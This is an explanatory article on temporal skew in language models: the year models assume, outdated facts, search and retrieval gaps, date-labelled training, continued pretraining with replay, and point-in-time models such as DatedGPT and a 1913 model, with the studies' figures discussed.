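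Before post-training, the year the models gave averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and stage, and they assigned their chosen year a probability of only about 4% to 6%. In one case, the answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, both OLMo 2 models answered every prompt with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, and assigned it a probability of more than 50%.

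To find out whether the examples caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the smaller model. For one copy, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. It still settled on a single year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. For eight other copies, they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, and the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount. Training to follow instructions apparently teaches a model to commit to one year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year.

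A developer that reuses old post-training examples could therefore produce a model that outputs an old year as the current one, even though its pretraining text is recent. This might explain cases like Willison's, though nobody outside Google can check.

The year a model states and the year implied by its choice of tense also seem to depend on different parts of the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in those numbers that controlled the choice of tense. When they copied its value from one year's prompt into another's, the tense changed to match the first. They found no location that consistently affected the stated year across different wordings of the question.

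### Moving the assumed year

The simplest way to update a model is to put the date in its system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with a date in the system prompt stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version without this training. But the associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases with the training and 1.4% without it.

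The 1.7% is less discouraging if the goal is only to move a model forward by a year or two. With either version, the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched, and six did. The prompt worked for some years close to the end of the training data, but it could not make the model write as if it were 1950 or 2200.

The researchers also tried the models fine-tuned on shifted years, along with weight editing, which changes selected parameters directly. They used a technique called ROME to change the stated year and one called MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, to change the links between years and tenses. The table shows the stated year and then the associative year for three of the targets:

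| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in system prompt, with training | 2008, 2020 | 2029, 2029 | 2041, 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2008, 2020 | 2030, 2029 | 2041, 2040 |
| Editing the stated year | 2008, 2022 | 2029, 2022 | 2041, 2020 |
| Editing the year–tense links | 2023, 2005 | 2023, 2029 | 2023, 2041 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year exactly to its target in only one of eight models, and to within three years of it in two others. Each weight edit worked well on the year it was meant to change and hardly affected the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no method shifts both years at once. None did so across the full range of targets, but the system prompt moved both years to 2029. Applying both edits to the same model would be an obvious next test.

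Larger models don't reliably do better. With only a system prompt, the 4-billion, 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 stated every target year correctly. The associative year matched the target in about 1% of cases for the two smaller versions and 53.3% for the largest. Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 29.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

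### Does the wrong tense matter?

The year a model assumes it is may not matter much for most uses of a chatbot. If the system prompt contains today's date, the model can usually repeat it, and users can easily spot when the model writes "will be" about a past event.

The association would matter more if it also affected whether a model treats an event as real. That could explain the February 2026 Gemini transcripts, in which the prompt contained the correct date but Gemini still treated that year's news as fiction in its reasoning. The cause may instead be that Gemini trained on many invented test scenarios, or, as a reader of the blog post suggested, that its training to resist malicious instructions made it suspicious of strange text.

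Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether models with an outdated tense are more likely to reject true news. Comparing the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models would be a rough test, because both state the right year but differ greatly in tense. If tense matters, the smaller model should reject more true reports, though a researcher would have to account for its lower general ability.

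The associative year is a bigger obstacle for people who want a model to act as if it were in the past. If a historian asks for a conversation set in 1988, OLMo 2 1B can state that the year is 1988, but it still uses the past tense for events up to about 2022.

### Answers from several years at once

Even a model with the right date may answer with an old fact. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested models on 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta with a September 2022 cutoff, gave answers that best matched the correct ones for 2019.

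The researchers then tried to align the model to a more recent year. In the prompting method, they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five sample questions and answers. In the fine-tuning method, they trained the model on questions with no date and the answers for the target year. They used questions that the model could already answer at least some of the time, because they wanted to bring out stored knowledge instead of adding new facts. The scores below are F1, based on the words that an answer shares with the correct one, multiplied by 100:

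| Version of LLaMA2-70B | Answers for 2021 | Answers for 2022 | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning the model to 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%, but a prompt that included the date did almost as well without training. The last row shows a variant trained to answer each question from the latest year for which it knew an answer, and to name that year. This variant was slightly less accurate on 2022 answers but scored highest when an answer from any year counted.

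The scores in the last column are much higher partly because the questions had about 16 different answers on average, so naming almost any former champion or officeholder could earn credit. The gap between 17.2 and 55.9 therefore overstates how much recent knowledge the model was failing to use. After alignment, the score for 2022 was still only about 28.

The model was easiest to align to 2019, three years before its cutoff. Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because the training text contained too little about the latest years, which fits the evidence that people keep writing about events long after they happen. Aligning the model to 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the unaligned level.

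Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not make the model more current. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an ordinary trivia set, moved its answers toward 2017, probably because the trivia dated from around then. Old post-training examples may therefore affect which facts a model gives as well as which year it states.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but doesn't use. They collected 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, in posts including head of state, chief executive and sports coach. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the question had no date, the models preferred the previous officeholder to the successor in 53% to 54% of cases.

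The researchers then looked for cases in which a model gave the successor's name a reasonable probability when the question included a date, but preferred the predecessor when it didn't. These made up 4% to 10% of the changes that a model could recall. The problem was most common for heads of state, at 7% to 24%. That might be because so much has been written about former presidents and monarchs, but the researchers didn't count mentions.

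In these cases, a simple date prefix recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. These figures overstate how well the prefix works on outdated answers in general, because the researchers had selected the cases partly for responding to a date. For many of the other outdated answers, the newer name was missing from the model or stored too weakly for a date to help.

Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector to identify the affected questions in advance, but it did little better than chance. A developer can avoid the need for a detector by adding the date to every question. A model given the right date can still get the fact wrong, however. Ammar Khodja and colleagues varied the dates in questions about the past, and even when the dates were whole years, their most reliable model answered every question correctly for only about 10% of the facts.

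### Looking up the news

Most chatbots can now search the web, so their models should not need to store recent facts. The system finds relevant pages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a model with older training data answered questions as well as a newer one when both had the relevant article.

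Web search can bring a chatbot's answers up to date only if the chatbot uses it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a Wired editor asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Wired called this expected behavior for a model whose training data ended in September 2024.

The Columbia Journalism Review disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), reporting that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in that time, so CJR blames the error on the automatic system that decides when to search. Searches cost money and slow down the answer, so chatbots don't run one for every question. A question about whether something happened can seem answerable from stored knowledge.

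It seems unlikely that ChatGPT failed because there was too little to find in the first few hours. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, relays that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right in the same test. Like ChatGPT, Perplexity, an AI search company, got it wrong. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have used fewer resources to answer it.

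Products from one company can differ too. In a forum post titled *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes how Google's coding agent offered to add references about a war to a website. The links it added did not exist, and its explanation was that 2026 had not happened yet. When the user asked Gemini's ordinary chat service, it supplied several good, current links.

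A model may also ignore the text it has retrieved. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) reports that models tend to give their stored answer when a prompt contains evidence both for and against it, and that larger models do so more. This is a serious weakness for questions about recent events, because a search for a country's leader can easily return one page from this week and several from last year. The paper suggests organizing the retrieved facts by time before the model answers, and reports consistent improvements on questions about changing facts.

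In Earp's simpler exchange, the pasted passage contained no conflicting evidence, but ChatGPT still rejected it. One conversation can't show how often this happens. The rate probably also depends on whether the evidence comes from a user, who might be mistaken or joking, or from the chatbot's own search.

### When the results are mostly current news

Search can also create the opposite skew, toward the latest news. If a former minister was arrested yesterday, a search for the name may return mostly reports of the arrest. A chatbot that relies on those results would say little about the minister's twenty years in politics, even if its training data came from a broad crawl.

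Models that rank search results may add to this. Some search systems use a language model as a reranker, to reorder the pages from a first search. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then gave the passages invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again. The new top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than the original top ten, depending on the model and the set of queries.

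This measure probably exaggerates the preference for new dates. The top ten passages initially had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would bring in newer dates, even if the model ignored dates. The movement elsewhere in the list is also hard to interpret, because random reshuffling would make the top newer and the bottom older too.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked four open models to choose the more relevant one. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average, depending on the model and the level of relevance. Some close decisions might have changed with any added text, so the true effect of the dates could be smaller. In the ranking experiment, larger models were generally less affected than smaller ones.

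Some preference for new pages is useful, since a page from 2025 is usually a better guide to who holds an office than one from 1980. But website owners can easily exploit this preference by changing the date on a page without updating its contents, and search engines have long had to deal with this.

Very recent results also contain more claims that nobody has checked yet. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated them. This happened both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the claims, so a published correction didn't always help.

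*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results with a different kind of falsehood, false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The US broadcaster NPR developed the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

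The two tests used different claims, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Long-running propaganda may have been debunked many times by the time a chatbot searches for it, while a fake image from this morning may have no correction yet.

Both tests also show why developers can't stop models from rejecting real news by making them accept whatever they read. Before US forces captured a foreign president, a report that they had done so would have been a fairly typical hoax. The skepticism that protects a user from a fake image can also lead a model to reject news of a real prize. A model would do better to search for surprising news and, if it can't, to give the date when its knowledge ends instead of denying the report.

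### Editing single facts

When only a few facts have changed, a developer could edit the model's parameters instead of retraining it or relying on search. But changing one expression of a fact need not change the others. In the experiments on the current year, OLMo 2 1B output the new year after the ROME edit but still used grammar that fit the old one. An edit that names a new prime minister might also leave the model's answers about the cabinet or the prime minister's spouse unchanged.

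Edits can also be less precise than they seem. Hossain and colleagues found a direction in their models' internal numbers that separated dated questions from undated ones. Temporarily shifting the numbers in that direction, without changing the model's parameters, switched the answer to the newer name in 29% to 62% of the cases where the model had stored both names. But a shift of the same size in a random direction did so in 18% to 31% of them, so part of the apparent success came from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Putting a date in the prompt worked better than either shift.

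The number of edits needed is another problem. The 8,746 changes of officeholder in that study cover 15 years and only five kinds of post, or nearly 600 edits a year. Somebody would also have to notice each change, including those in offices that get little news coverage.

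## Can the skew be corrected in the data before training?

Fixing a finished model one fact at a time is slow, so developers might do better to fix the dataset. They can choose which people to include by some rule other than fame, keep fewer documents about the most famous people, label documents with dates, or continue training on newer crawls. Each method corrects part of the skew but has a drawback, often that it discards data, and none can add coverage that nobody produced at the time.

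### Writing down where the data came from

The easiest step is to document the data without changing it. In the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed, a dataset's creators record, along with dates, what larger set the items come from, how they sampled the items, and whether anyone checked that the sample represents that set.

A programmer in 2026 would learn from good answers that a set of faces shows the news of 2003. But even careful documentation has gaps. Gebru and colleagues wrote sample datasheets for two datasets, which they picked largely because the creators had documented them so well. Their datasheet for LFW lists the collection period as "Unknown". In the other, for a set of movie reviews, they presume that the sample was meant to be random and add that nobody tested whether it was representative. Other datasets are probably documented less well, but nobody seems to have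 counted how many come with answers to these questions.

### Parliaments and Flickr

Researchers can also choose whose faces to include without relying on the news. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each member counts once, regardless of how much news coverage they receive. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues cite this result as a reason to document datasets.

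A parliamentary roster introduces other skews. Everyone on it is an adult who won or was given a seat, and the photographs are formally posed. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose countries with many women in parliament, so their dataset doesn't represent parliaments in general. The roster also becomes outdated when the next election replaces some of its members.

FairFace, a dataset by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, has about 108,000 faces, with roughly balanced numbers from seven racial groups. The faces come mostly from photographs that people posted on Flickr, and most of the people shown were never in the news. But the Flickr photographs only show people whose picture someone with a camera shared publicly on the site, and the Flickr collection behind the dataset ends in 2014. FairFace also gives no names, so developers can't use it to train software to recognize particular people.

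### A cap of 20 pictures

If a developer already has a news collection, a simple correction is to limit the number of pictures per person. In this invented example, a news feed supplies 650 pictures of five people, and the developer keeps at most 20 of each, chosen at random:

| Person | Pictures before | Share before | Pictures after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 500 | 76.9% | 20 | 28.6% |
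| Foreign minister | 100 | 15.4% | 20 | 28.6% |
| Tennis player | 40 | 6.2% | 20 | 28.6% |
| Judge | 8 | 1.2% | 8 | 11.4% |
| Doctor | 2 | 0.3% | 2 | 2.9% |

The shares look much better, but the cap removes 89% of the pictures. The loss is greater for software that learns from pairs of pictures of the same person, because the number of possible pairs drops from 130,509 to 599. The cap can also remove every example of an unusual kind of picture. If only ten of the president's 500 pictures were taken from the side, the cap has about a two-in-three chance of removing all ten.

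The doctor gains nothing except a larger share of a smaller set.

Reweighting keeps every picture. If each picture of the president counts one twenty-fifth as much as before, the president has the same total weight as under the cap, but the side views stay in the data. Giving all five people equal weight would be riskier. Each picture of the doctor would then count 250 times as much as each picture of the president, so the model might memorize the doctor's two photographs, and one wrong label would do a lot of damage.

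In LFW, a cap of 20 pictures per person would remove 1,148 pictures of the seven politicians in the scikit-learn tutorial, or 8.7% of the dataset. It would hardly change the proportion of men. LFW's official test draws people at random before drawing their pictures, which provides part of the benefit of a cap without deleting anything.

Equal shares do not always lead to equal accuracy either. In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained models on sets with different proportions of men and women. The balanced sets didn't produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set had more pictures of men than of women. They varied gender, not fame, but the same caution probably applies to a cap. A developer who wants software to work as well on obscure people as on famous ones has to test it on obscure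 people.

### Which copy should stay?

Removing near-duplicates is the closest equivalent to a cap for web text, since many old copies of an article can outweigh the current one. The result depends on which copy is kept.

*TiC-LM* includes a small test of this. The researchers removed duplicates within each month's crawl and also pages that matched earlier months, in windows of ten months. Models then predicted names in Wikipedia slightly better, with perplexity up to about 0.5% lower, but did worse on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, where perplexity was about 4% to 6% higher. The researchers suspect that there was little text about NumPy to begin with and that the stricter rule removed some of it. If so, the rule could also remove text about people in the long tail, whose few pages might be near-copies of one another.

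This rule also keeps the oldest copy in each window, which is the wrong one for a developer who wants current facts. Keeping the newest would be better, but it isn't possible when a model trains on each month's data as it arrives, because the model has already learned from the old copy.

Developers can also balance a corpus by date. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents from each of ten years and 2 million from the latest year. Cutting every year to 2 million would discard 78% of the corpus. Repeating the latest documents five times would keep everything, but it would also multiply any skew in them. If half of them are about one election, the model would train on coverage of that election five times as often.

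### Telling the model when a text was written

A model trained on both "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" gets no direct signal that the two were true at different times. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried putting the year in front of every training example, as in "year: 2018".

They used a million news articles from each year and trained on 2010 to 2018. One model trained on all nine years without labels, and another trained on the same articles with labels. They also trained nine separate models, one per year. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for filling in missing names and dates in news and for completing statements about facts that change:

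| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, date labels | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The date labels helped in every column, but only by 1.5 to 2.4 points. When only the labeled model got a changing fact right, the undated model had often named whoever was more prominent during the training period. So date labels can reduce one effect of prominence skew without changing the number of articles about each person.

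Date labels also made the model easier to update. The labeled model could learn from new articles in about a thirtieth of the training steps needed for retraining, without losing older knowledge. Its advantage over the undated model shrank when the training period extended back to 2004, perhaps because a model of the same size then had more facts to store.

All of these models trained on equal numbers of articles per year, so the experiment doesn't show how much the even sampling helped. News is also easier to sample by year than most web text, because articles usually carry a publication date. For most pages in a broad crawl, the only reliable date is the crawl date, so a date label can be misleading about when the text was written.

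In the earlier example, ten old copies of an article name Smith as prime minister and one new copy names Jones. With correct date labels, a model can learn that Smith belongs to 2019 and Jones to 2023. But if six of the old copies come from a 2023 crawl and the labels give the crawl date, six of the seven copies labeled 2023 name Smith. A model that matched those frequencies would give an 86% probability that Smith was prime minister in 2023.

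*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate groups of parameters, called experts, on two-year slices of web text, divided by collection date. When a question concerns a given year, the system switches off every expert trained on newer slices. This reduced answers that were wrong for the period by roughly 15% on a set of 10,000 questions, but the model did slightly worse than an ordinary one on eight general tests. Switching off the later experts keeps out newer text, but the remaining experts were still trained on many pages written before their slice's two-year period.

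Work on other kinds of labels suggests another drawback. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses, not dates, in front of documents. A model trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests. Leaving the address off a tenth of the data raised the average to 56.4, probably because ordinary test questions come without an address and the first model had never been trained on text without one.

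*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring hidden information from short prompts, but caught up on longer ones. Users often ask short questions without a date, such as "Who is the prime minister?", so a developer using date labels would probably want to leave some documents unlabeled.

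### Adding new crawls without losing old ones

Labels help a model sort its training text, but it still needs text about recent events. Retraining from scratch on a larger collection is expensive. Continued pretraining is cheaper because it trains an existing model on newer text, but the model tends to forget what it learned before.

*TiC-LM* measured this trade-off. The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on the earliest monthly crawl, from May 2013, then updated it on each of the 113 later ones in order. Some runs used part of each update for replay, which means training again on text from earlier months. One version split each update evenly between the new month and all the earlier ones. Another gave every month so far an equal share, so by the hundredth month the newest crawl gets only 1% of the update, or about 29 million of 2.9 billion tokens.

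The table shows how each version's perplexity compares with that of a model trained on all the months at once. A positive number is worse:

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

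Training only on new text fit the current month best but caused by far the most forgetting. Half replay removed nearly all of the forgetting and fit new text slightly worse. A third version combined half replay with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) that shrank from month to month. It nearly matched the series of retrained models on earlier months and did better on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation.

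Part of that saving comes from comparing one updated model with seven separately retrained ones. The seven used 1.16 trillion tokens in total and the updated model used 440 billion, but each retrained model was trained on at most half as many tokens as the updated one. When the updated model had been trained on the same number of tokens as the latest retrained model, it did worse on earlier months. Updating takes fewer tokens to produce a new model every month, but the updated model doesn't learn more from the same amount of text.

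Replay also improves predictions on some subjects and worsens them on others. With half replay, perplexity was about 4% lower than with new text only on current questions and answers about mathematics, and about 3% lower on NumPy's documentation. It was about 3% higher on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, because much of the replayed text was written before the library came out in 2016. Replay would probably also help with a nineteenth-century poet and hurt with a newly appointed minister, but nobody has tested its effect on text about people.

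Results were more encouraging on news pages. Models trained with half replay and the shrinking learning rate forgot much less old news than models trained only on new text, and fit current news just as well. *TiC-LM* suggests this may be because the share of news in the crawls fell sharply in 2017. Replaying earlier months therefore adds more news as well as older text. This helps a model learn how news articles read, but it also exposes the model again every month to the people who were in the news from 2013 to 2016.

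Models often did best on Wikipedia facts from a given month only years after they had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay. This fits the evidence that people keep writing about events for years. A model updated in January therefore probably won't know January's news well by February.

Replay also requires keeping the old text. If Common Crawl deletes the articles that publishers have asked it to remove, developers without their own copies can no longer replay them.

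### Freezing a model on purpose

Some researchers want a model with no information from after a certain date. If an economist asks an ordinary model to predict the 2008 stock market crash from the news of 2007, a correct answer is weak evidence that it can forecast, because its training data includes accounts of the crash. Economists call this lookahead bias. A point-in-time model avoids it by training only on text available before the chosen date.

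TiMaGPT was an early series, which Kocur describes as twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. The developers trained each model on news and on Wikipedia articles reconstructed as they stood at the time. According to *TiC-LM*, the models did about equally well on ordinary tests regardless of their cutoff year.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with web text in *DatedGPT*. They trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They selected pages by crawl date, which keeps later text out but lets older pages in, so the 2015 model wasn't trained only on text written in 2015.

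Post-training is harder to keep free of later information, because sample answers written today, whether by people or models, can include it. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only content from the source document and a fixed list of function words such as "and" or "it". A program rejected every pair that broke this rule.

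The main drawback of this approach is that the models are small and less capable. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, and all twelve are tiny by current standards. But a later cutoff adds little general ability. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 on seven standard tests, and the 2024 model averaged 41.8.

Yan and colleagues also measured the size of the lookahead bias. They asked the models whether 61,290 headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then checked the next day's returns. When the model predated the headline, a rise of one standard deviation in its rating went with a return 0.28 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, whose training data could have included what happened next, the figure was 0.33, so the bias added only about a sixth.

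### How can anyone tell that later text got in?

A simple way to check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data is to ask the model about events after its cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested whether the ChronoGPT models could name the winners of five US presidential elections. Models with cutoffs before the election got none right. They answered Bill Clinton for 2000, George W. Bush for 2008, and Joe Biden for 2024, each the sitting president at the time, as one would expect from models trained on that period's news. Five questions are too few to rule out a leak, though, and the paper warns that wrong publication dates can let later text in.

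A model can also answer correctly without a leak. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Blind guessing should give 0.5, but a ChronoGPT model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. The researchers attribute this to general associations with dates and periods.

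The researchers conclude that a model suspected of remembering the answers should be compared, on the same questions, with models that cannot know them. By that standard, six of seven modern models remembered something about past growth. The researchers could not detect any benefit from this memory in actual growth forecasts, but they calculate that their test would have missed a benefit of a few percent. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the one from share prices.

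Other checks score how easily a model predicts a text, and treat unusually easy prediction as a sign that the text was in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these scores mostly sorted documents by period and type, not by whether the model had been trained on them. Searching the training text works better where developers have published it. In OLMo 2's corpus, the latest statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's policy committee date from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's reported cutoff.

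### Models from 1913 and 1918

Historical models are a harder test of these methods, because libraries and websites have added modern text to old documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English printed between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, catalog numbers, web addresses and editors' credits. They also restricted post-training answers to words from the old sources, much as Yan and colleagues did.

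To look for leaks, the researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, from 1700 to 2025, and measured how well models predicted a description of each event with its year. Historical models predicted events less well from around their cutoffs onward, while a modern Llama model showed no such change. The researchers then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. One version of the 1913 model got 0.1% of the events after 1913 fully right, or about one in 1,168.

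This is only weak reassurance, because the same version got only 6.2% of the events before the cutoff right, and it had presumably read about many of those. If a model recalls so little of what it has read, the test would also miss most leaks. Luo and colleagues make a similar point, and they did find leaked text. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to series of volumes that the library catalog dated by their first year, so a series that began before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later.

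They also report that Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the US president of 1936, which they count as a leak. The answer might have been a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930.

Before training, Kocur searched the Polish corpus of 1800 to 1918 for later text, using signs such as the words "hitler" and "gestapo", copyright notices, and later years in date phrases. Many of the matches were genuine old text. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had turned the year 1289 into 1989. After checking such cases, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the collection, including 418 duplicates. Known later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of what remains, mostly because the source library classified translations by the date of the original work.

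A leak test could make the filter look more effective than it is if the test uses the same words as the filter. If a developer deletes every document containing "gestapo", that word will be hard for the model to predict. Kocur therefore repeated the test with 14 later words that the filter had never used, including the Polish for "penicillin", "radar" and "supermarket". These words were just as hard for the largest model to predict.

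When Kocur gave this model the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it continued with the year 1896 and the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently confusing it with a dynastic union. Even with a strict cutoff, a model answers questions about later events with the closest match from its own period.

### Old print had its own celebrities

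A date limit controls when the text was written but doesn't control whom it is about. Apart from later text that leaked in, the 1913 model's training text doesn't mention smartphones or world wars, but the people it covers still depend on which books publishers chose to print and libraries chose to keep. Almost 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's collections, and US publications dominate.

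The Polish corpus is more like a news feed, since 94% of its scanned documents are issues of periodicals. One source, the Jagiellonian Digital Library, supplied 79% of the text. About 62% of the scanned documents were published in Austria-Hungary (which included Kraków) and 23% in the Russian Empire (which included Warsaw). A Kraków politician may therefore be more prominent in this corpus than an equally famous one from Warsaw.

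Some of the gaps arose when the corpus was built in 2026. The Polish National Library has the best collection of the period's press, according to Kocur, but its server blocked access to the text that summer. The text later became available without a login, too late to be included. A cleaning step also dropped lines with few alphabetic words, which removed parts of tables and price lists. People known mainly from such lists would therefore appear slightly less in the corpus.

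### What should a corpus match?

All of these corrections need a target for what the corpus should contain, and reasonable targets differ. In the invented example at the start, person A has one year of heavy coverage and person B has twenty years of lighter coverage. If the corpus mirrored the latest month's coverage at the time of the first crawl, A would get 91% of their combined pages. If it treated people equally, A would get 50%. If it mirrored the general population, it would hardly include either of them.

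A developer who keeps the documents' dates can produce a different mix for each purpose, but then has to train a separate model on each one. For a single general-purpose model, the developer has to choose one target's mix or a compromise that matches none of the targets exactly.

Lasting importance is hard to judge even a century later. The leak test for the 1913 model, for example, reflects a modern view of history. Its events come from today's Wikipedia, and Luo and colleagues kept only the questions that a current Gemini model could answer. The test therefore can't show whether the model has learned about people who were very important in 1913 but have since been forgotten.

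Correcting the data toward lasting importance would defeat the purpose of a point-in-time model. In 1913, Gavrilo Princip was an unknown student. Only someone who knew that he would assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand the following year would give him extra weight, and that choice would leak information about the future into the corpus even if no later documents were added.
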